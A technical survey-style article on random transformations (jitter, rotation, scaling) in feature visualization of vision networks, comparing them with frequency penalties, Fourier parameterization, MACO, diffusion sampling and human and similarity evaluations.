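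The example favors transformations because it ignores the blur from rotating and rescaling, which would weaken the edge somewhat, and contains no noise that survives a shift. A penalty would reduce such noise, but transformations would leave it at full strength. The example also has only one peak, so it can't show a preconditioner leading the optimization to a different one.

This example suggests why people combine the methods. Transformations and preconditioning together would give (0.95, 0.26, 0) at time 3, and waiting longer would bring in the edge without the artifact. Olah and colleagues found that the combination gave better pictures than preconditioning alone.

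### What the early comparisons found

For Mahendran and Vedaldi, the smoothness penalty was important for clean reconstructions, and jitter was an addition that made the pictures crisper.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, tried to reproduce this method on a close variant of AlexNet and found that images made with total variation alone looked as good as those made with total variation and jitter. However, they enforced smoothness differently, running 100 more iterations after each step toward higher activation to find a nearby image with low total variation. This may have left little noise for jitter to remove. Both groups judged the images by eye, so the disagreement could also come from taste or the choice of examples.

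In the same comparison, a Gaussian blur that faded during the run worked as well as total variation when combined with jitter. The paper attributes the good overall structure to the early blur and the extra sharpness to jitter. On this account, jitter supplements the frequency penalty but does not replace it.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe two problems that jitter doesn't fix. Colors remain unnatural, and the picture fills with repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. Both are expected, since shifting an image doesn't change its colors, and an ostrich head still activates the "ostrich" unit after moving a few pixels.

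"Multifaceted Feature Visualization" got more natural colors by starting from the average of 15 similar photographs instead of random noise. To reduce the repetition of objects across the image, it first produced a heavily smoothed image, which tended to contain one blurry object, and then sharpened mainly the center. For most of this process, it allowed jitter only within a small area around the middle. Unrestricted jitter may therefore contribute to the repetition, although the paper changed several other things at once.

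#### Scores and an unequal notebook

Lucid's tutorial gives one numerical comparison of pixels with the Fourier parameterization. For channel 2 of GoogLeNet's mixed4a layer, the score after 512 steps was 809 with pixels and 1,191 (47% higher) with Fourier variables and decorrelated colors. Both runs used the default transformations.

The increase is consistent with preconditioning speeding up the search, whereas transformations lowered the score in the same tutorial. However, these are single runs, and the tutorial turned on the Fourier variables and the color correction together. A higher score could also mean either that the search moved faster toward the same maximum or that it moved toward a better one.

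The companion notebook on noise seems to offer a direct comparison of frequency penalties with transformation robustness. It visualizes one GoogLeNet channel, 452 in layer mixed4b, first without regularization, then with penalties, and then with mild random transformations. But the code of Lucid's notebook gives the methods different starting conditions:

| Run | Variables | Colors | Regularizer |
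|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Pixels | Correlated | None |
| Frequency penalty | Pixels | Correlated | Total variation, blur and a penalty on pixel values |
| Transformation robustness | Fourier | Decorrelated | Jitter, scaling and rotation |

The first two runs turn off the Fourier parameterization and color decorrelation. The transformation run leaves both settings unspecified, and both are on by default according to Lucid's style transfer notebook. The transformation run therefore also uses preconditioning, which may account for some of its advantage over the penalties. The penalty run combines three penalties, so it can't show how any one of them performs.

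The notebook's last code block has separate switches for decorrelation and transformations. A user could get a fairer result by turning off decorrelation and leaving transformations on, although that block uses Lucid's stronger default transformations.

The style-transfer notebook contains a better-matched comparison. It redraws a photograph of Big Ben in the style of *The Starry Night*, first with all the defaults, which give a good result, and then with pixels and correlated colors, both with and without transformations. Lucid's developers say the optimization was much harder with these settings, and they enlarge part of the image made without transformations to show its checkerboard pattern. The notebook doesn't include a run with Fourier variables but without transformations, which would show how much preconditioning can do alone.

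Lucent's documentation says that pixel variables tend to produce grainy, high-frequency patterns, and its pixel example uses the default transformations. Random transformations apparently don't remove all the noise from pixel optimization. This and the 2017 finding that the combination works best make it hard to credit the well-known images to transformation robustness alone.

### Later methods

The 2017 recipe combines transformations with the Fourier parameterization. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the recipe fails on large modern classifiers however many transformations they add. They say the original 2017 work needed at least a dozen for the VGG network, but the 2017 article lists six operations and shows images from GoogLeNet.

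Their evidence for the failure comes from a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. They made ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged the strength of each frequency across them. The images had far more energy at high frequencies than real photographs did, a problem they had not seen with the older networks LeNet and VGG. They suspect that the weights favoring low frequencies stop working in very deep models. This is plausible because the weights only slow the high frequencies, so a persistent gradient can still build them up.

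Øygard had already found that blurring worked less well on deeper networks. It worked well on a network with five convolutional layers, but on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet the centre of the picture looked right while the edges filled with random detail. Øygard guessed that every layer discards some information about the image, and that small errors in reconstructing it accumulate.

Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, replaces the weights with a fixed limit. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of natural images and optimizes only the phases:

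maximize over φ: E[f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))]

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. High frequencies can no longer build up, however long the program runs. Fel and colleagues let the phases vary because people recognize objects mainly by phase.

The τ in the formula is still a random transformation, for which MACO uses random crops and added noise. A random crop changes how the picture lines up with the network's grid, so it keeps at least part of jitter's effect. Keeping that effect makes sense because fixing the magnitudes limits the amount of fine detail but doesn't prevent its placement from exploiting the grid.

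Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 recipe and a pixel-based method, using images of whole classes, and report that MACO did better both by eye and by their scores. One score measures how closely an image resembles real images of its class. MACO has an advantage on that score because it takes its magnitudes from real images. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the fixed magnitudes from that of the different transformations.

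#### Sampling instead of climbing

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to searching for a single best image at all. They classify the 2017 recipe, MACO and the newer VITAL (Gorgun and colleagues, 2025) as methods that search for a peak. In a space with many dimensions, the peak of a distribution can be quite unlike a typical sample. For example, a standard bell curve in 10,000 dimensions peaks at zero, but almost every sample lies about 100 units away. Random transformations don't answer this objection, because the program still looks for one image with the best average score.

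They look instead for a whole distribution of images that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a chosen average activation. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where p is the distribution of natural images, s is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly the activation counts. To draw samples, they use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and push each step toward higher activation. The algorithm, EnergyDPS, uses no random transformations. In the terms of the 2017 article it is a learned prior, with the usual uncertainty over which details come from the network under study.

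They compared it with MACO on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model, after tuning both methods to similar activations:

| | MACO | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 16.51 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP (image quality) | 0.423 | 0.579 |
| NRQM (image quality) | 4.49 | 6.78 |
| Seconds per image | 48 | 96 |

Four human raters also found EnergyDPS's images clearer on average, though one scored the two methods almost equally. On features from a later layer, the QualiCLIP scores were nearly equal, at 0.427 and 0.428.

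Zhou and colleagues didn't test the 2017 recipe, so these results provide little evidence about it. They also describe MACO as optimizing pixels directly, while the published method optimizes phases, so it's unclear how closely their version matches it. Both automatic scores are higher for good-looking images, which a diffusion model produces almost by design. Fel and colleagues had left learned priors out of their own benchmark for a similar reason.

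Zhou and colleagues tested how much the diffusion model matters by replacing it with one trained only on faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.579 to 0.479, while the NRQM score hardly changed.

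## Limits, tests and use on newer models

Random transformations usually lower the activation that an optimized image reaches. This is a problem when a researcher wants to measure the activation as well as look at the image, as André Longon did in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*. Each block of layers in ResNet18 adds its input to the result it computes. Longon suspected that some channels respond to a small version of a pattern in the input and a larger version in the computed result, so that the sum responds to both. To find them, Longon optimized one image for the input and another for the computed result, then measured how strongly each activated the sum. A channel qualified only if the two activations were within a factor of 1.5 of each other, so one badly optimized image could change whether it qualified.

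With strong jitter, the finished images did not reliably activate the central neuron. Longon gave up some of the clarity that jitter provides and chose different settings for different blocks:

| Block | Distance between neighbouring neurons | First jitter | Second jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4 pixels | None | None |
| 2.0 | 8 pixels | None | None |
| 2.1, before the sum | 8 pixels | 4 pixels | 2 pixels |
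| 3.0 | 16 pixels | 4 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Later blocks | 16 or 32 pixels | 16 pixels | 8 pixels |

Jitter interferes with a neuron objective most in the early layers, where it may also be less necessary. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* reports clear images from the early layers of a diffusion model with only a basic version of its method, probably because the gradient passes back through few convolutional blocks.

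Changing the jitter between blocks could have affected Longon's comparison. One block's output is the next block's input, so in block 3.1, where 46 channels passed the test, one of the compared images may have had 4 pixels of jitter and the other 16.

Jitter can also leave some noise behind. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) studied networks that learned by trial and error to steer simulated robot arms, using camera images 64 pixels square. Of the several regularizers tried, Gaussian blur combined with random scaling and jitter gave the best pictures, but some high-frequency patterns from strided convolutions remained.

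One likely reason is that they ran only 20 steps. In the earlier example of random alignments, the real preference after 20 steps is about 2.8 times as large as the leftover noise (10 against 3.6). After the 2,560 steps of the 2017 recipe, it is about 32 times as large.

### Patterns that survive the transformations

More steps don't help against a meaningless pattern that excites the network in every position and at every angle. Athalye and colleagues showed how to make such patterns in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Early adversarial examples often lost some of their effect when someone rotated or shifted the picture, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Athalye and colleagues got around this by optimizing the average result over many random transformations, a method they called Expectation Over Transformation. Transformation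 robustness uses the same objective.

For flat images, the transformations included rescaling, rotation and random noise. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues treated rendering the object from a random viewpoint as the transformation and optimized the object's surface texture. They then 3D-printed the objects, which fooled classifiers over a wide range of viewpoints. This is a much harder test than a 5-degree rotation and a shift of a few pixels.

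Averaging doesn't prevent this. In the earlier example with four alignments, the real feature won by scoring 6 everywhere, but a meaningless pattern that scores 8 everywhere would beat it, however many shifts the program applies. An objective that includes the transformations rewards any robust pattern, whether or not it is meaningful.

This means we can't treat robustness as proof that a pattern is natural, but it doesn't tell us how often feature visualization produces robust patterns that are unnatural. An attacker starts from an ordinary picture and searches for a misleading one nearby, whereas feature visualization usually starts from noise and doesn't aim for a wrong answer. Unnatural patterns may also be harder to find when they must be robust, since they have to work under many conditions at once.

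#### Making the network robust instead

A different approach is to change the network. In adversarial training, the program looks for the most damaging small change δ to each training picture x and teaches the network to give the right answer y anyway:

minimize over θ: E[max over small δ of L(θ; x + δ, y)]

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that the internal representations of networks trained for adversarial robustness are approximately invertible, so an image can be recovered fairly well from them. The representations also make it possible to visualize the important features in the input directly.

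This helps show whether the noise comes only from an uneven gradient or also from what the network has learned, which the work on strides and pooling left open. Adversarial training changes the weights but leaves the strides and pooling layers in place. If it makes visualization easier, at least part of the problem probably lies in the weights. Transformations can fix that part only by steering the image away from some of the patterns to which the network is wrongly sensitive.

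Adversarial training is of limited use for studying an existing network that was trained normally, because retraining produces a different network, and clear pictures of the new one may not describe the old one.

### Comparisons with photographs

Clear images still might not help people understand the network. Two 2021 experiments, by Borowski and colleagues and by Zimmermann and colleagues, tested this on people by comparing optimized images with natural ones. According to *Probing the Probes*, Zimmermann and colleagues found that optimized images had little explanatory advantage over photographs that strongly activate the same unit. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) cites both experiments as evidence that people often struggle to interpret optimized images, although the images do seem to provide some information.

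A tie with photographs is disappointing because optimization was supposed to be better at isolating what causes a neuron's response. However, comparing finished visualizations with photographs provides little evidence about transformation robustness in particular. Testing whether transformations help people would require showing them images made with and without transformations.

#### Do the images take the same path through the network?

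Geirhos and colleagues devised a test that doesn't depend on human judgement. If an optimized image of a cat shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do, in the middle layers as well as the final ones.

They made images for the class units in the last layer of GoogLeNet, using the 2017 method. For each layer, they compared the activations from these images with the activations from photographs by Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists are ranked. They then rescaled the result:

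similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

In this formula, s_vis is the correlation between a class's photographs and its optimized image, s_same the correlation between photographs of the same class, and s_diff the correlation between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the network processes the optimized image like another photograph of the class. A score of 0 means the image has no more in common with the class than a photograph of a different class.

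The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A score near 0 means that a layer processes an optimized cat and a photographed cat about as differently as it processes a pizza and a photographed cat. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images.

I would expect some difference even from a good visualization, because photographs of a class share more than the object itself.

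Photographs of aeroplanes usually include sky, while an optimized image may show only wings. The method is partly meant to leave out the background, but doing so lowers the score. Geirhos and colleagues accept that simple features such as textures may differ. Their stronger evidence comes from the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects. In those layers, a useful picture of a cat should look at least somewhat like a cat.

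The test covers the whole 2017 recipe at one strength, so it can't show whether the transformations raise or lower the score. Repeating it at several strengths would be a straightforward way to find out.

#### What a maximum can tell us

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that there is a limit to what any method of this kind can guarantee. Suppose we know the images that activate a unit most and least, and the activation for each. We want to predict the activation f(x) for some other image x. Without looking at x, we can always guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range:

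error ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The theorem shows that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's activation f(x) from the two images can guarantee an error smaller than half the unit's activation range. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two images and the same two activations for which the prediction is off by at least half the range on some input. A second theorem shows that we can't even reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

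For example, suppose two functions of one variable both keep rising from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 one equals 0.1 and the other 0.9. Their highest and lowest points are identical, so we can't tell from those points which function we have, and any guess for the value at x = 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

The guarantee fails even when the function is known to be piecewise linear, always increasing or convex. It holds for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input, but a 224-by-224-pixel color image has 150,528 inputs.

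The theorem still applies when random transformations are used. They replace f(x) with the average g(x) = E[f(τ(x))], and we can infer no more about the rest of g from its highest point than we can about the rest of f from its own. A high average shows that the unit responds to slightly altered copies of the image, but those copies are all close to the same picture.

However, the theorem proves only that a misleading unit could exist, not that trained networks contain many of them. Researchers also rarely rely on one maximum and one minimum. They can make several images for the same unit, look at photographs that activate it to different degrees, and test their guesses on new pictures.

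#### Using the images with other evidence

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they regarded it as one tool among several. Geirhos and colleagues agree that it is useful for exploring a network, but they advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis and recommend always combining it with other methods, including examples from the dataset. Dai and colleagues found that visual impressions of their robot networks did not always match quantitative measures.

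Geirhos and colleagues also warn auditors that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

### Vision transformers and learned features

Researchers still use random transformations on networks quite unlike GoogLeNet. The patches in a vision transformer, often 16 pixels wide, form a grid much like that of a convolution with a stride of 16, so there is a reason to shift the image here too.

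*Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (Cowsik, He and Gromov, 2025) describes a network that sends each image patch through its own sequence of modules. Cowsik and colleagues recorded the route that a photograph's patches took, then optimized a new image so that its patches would take the same route. To regularize the optimization, they added random color shifts and random noise on each pixel to the usual transformations. They took both from a 2022 visual study by Ghiasi and colleagues of what vision transformers learn.

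At every step, Cowsik and colleagues applied a 6-pixel jitter, a rotation of up to 10 degrees and a change of scale of up to 10%. They also shifted the colors by replacing each color channel Θ with e^σ·Θ + ε, where σ and ε are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. This is a large change, since a σ of 1 multiplies the channel by about 2.7. The noise faded steadily to zero over 2,048 steps. They suggest that large shapes withstand noise better and therefore settle before the details do. Because they also used the Fourier parameterization and a total variation penalty, the pictures don't show the effect of the transformations alone.

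When three finished images were given back to the network, it classified the reconstructed hummingbird correctly, with a probability of 55%. It mistook a Welsh springer spaniel for a papillon, another breed of dog, and a bell pepper for a spotlight. None of its top five guesses for the pepper was a vegetable, so matching a photograph's route did not always preserve what the photograph showed.

#### Features from sparse autoencoders

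A channel often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one thing, which should make it easier to visualize than a channel.

*SALVE* applies this to a ResNet18 retrained on ten classes of photographs. For one feature, the optimized image developed from noise into round shapes and then into objects with the dimpled texture of golf balls. The autoencoder takes its input from a layer that averages each channel over all positions, so moving a golf ball around the image should change the feature's activation very little. Jitter therefore probably lowers the activation as little here as it does for a channel objective.

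*SALVE* also tests its features by changing the network. Weakening the main "church" feature in the final layer's weights reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on other classes. This is better evidence that the network relies on the feature than a recognizable picture would be.

#### Concept vectors

A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for an idea such as "car". Researchers usually find one by training a simple classifier to separate the activations for pictures with cars from those for pictures without. *Probing the Probes* uses Lucent's default transformations to check whether such vectors represent the intended concept. The program maximizes

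f(x) · v / |f(x)|

where f(x) is the layer's activations and v is the concept vector. The result is high when the activations point in the direction of v.

The image for "car" contained vegetation and stretches of road. To see how much the classifiers relied on such surroundings, the study trained a second set without any examples of the concept, using pictures that the first set had wrongly accepted as positive examples. Across 148 concepts, the second set still averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the first. The optimized images had therefore revealed a reliance on surroundings that the first set's high accuracy concealed.

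The photographs that best matched the "car" vector had the same problem, as they also contained roads and plants. For "building", maps of the important parts of each photograph showed a response to the upper corners, possibly a way of detecting sky. The other visualization methods did not easily reveal this response.

#### Diffusion models

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* provides the most direct evidence on transformations in a newer model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model works on a compressed version of the picture called a latent, in which each cell covers a square of about 8 by 8 pixels. The study transforms the latent instead of the picture, so its mildest jitter, one cell, moves the picture by about 8 pixels, and its strongest moves it by about 128. Rotating the latent only approximates rotating the picture, because the cells move but the content encoded in each cell doesn't turn.

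The study tried its four strengths on six ordinary channels and six autoencoder features, each with and without the noise that the model normally expects in its input. This gives 12 comparisons of each kind. The table counts how often each strength gave the best picture, as judged by eye:

| Strength | Jitter, rotation, scale | Ordinary channels | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 |
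| Mild | 1 cell, 5°, 1.1 | 8 | 2 |
| Medium | 8 cells, 15°, 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strong | 16 cells, 45°, 1.8 | 1 | 2 |
| No clear winner | | 0 | 4 |

For autoencoder features, the wins are spread evenly across transformation strengths, so there is no sign that any one is best. The study used the mild setting for these features too, partly because earlier work had used small transformations.

Strong transformations changed one feature's image from a muddy crowd into clear cables, but other methods also produced the cables. Penalizing latent values outside the normal range did so, as did keeping the latent's mean and variance close to normal. The transformations may simply have pushed the optimizer out of a poor solution, as several other changes could.

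The starting image mattered more. Optimizing from random noise produced only noise for every channel and feature tested, so the study started from an image that the diffusion model had generated with the chosen feature artificially strengthened. The study tuned one setting at a time and chose the type of starting image before tuning the transformations, so it didn't test whether stronger transformations could have made random starts work.

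Even with the final settings, a high activation did not guarantee a meaningful picture. One ordinary channel reached 14.3, far above its normal range of 3 to 5, on an image that mixed eyes, paws, feathers and fur. Another channel produced butterfly shapes at one stage of the diffusion process, but at two other stages it produced noise that differed with each random start.

Autoencoder features gave more consistent results. Visualizations of one feature repeatedly showed colored strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset images that activated it shared this diagonal composition but no object or texture, and the composition was hard to notice from those images alone.
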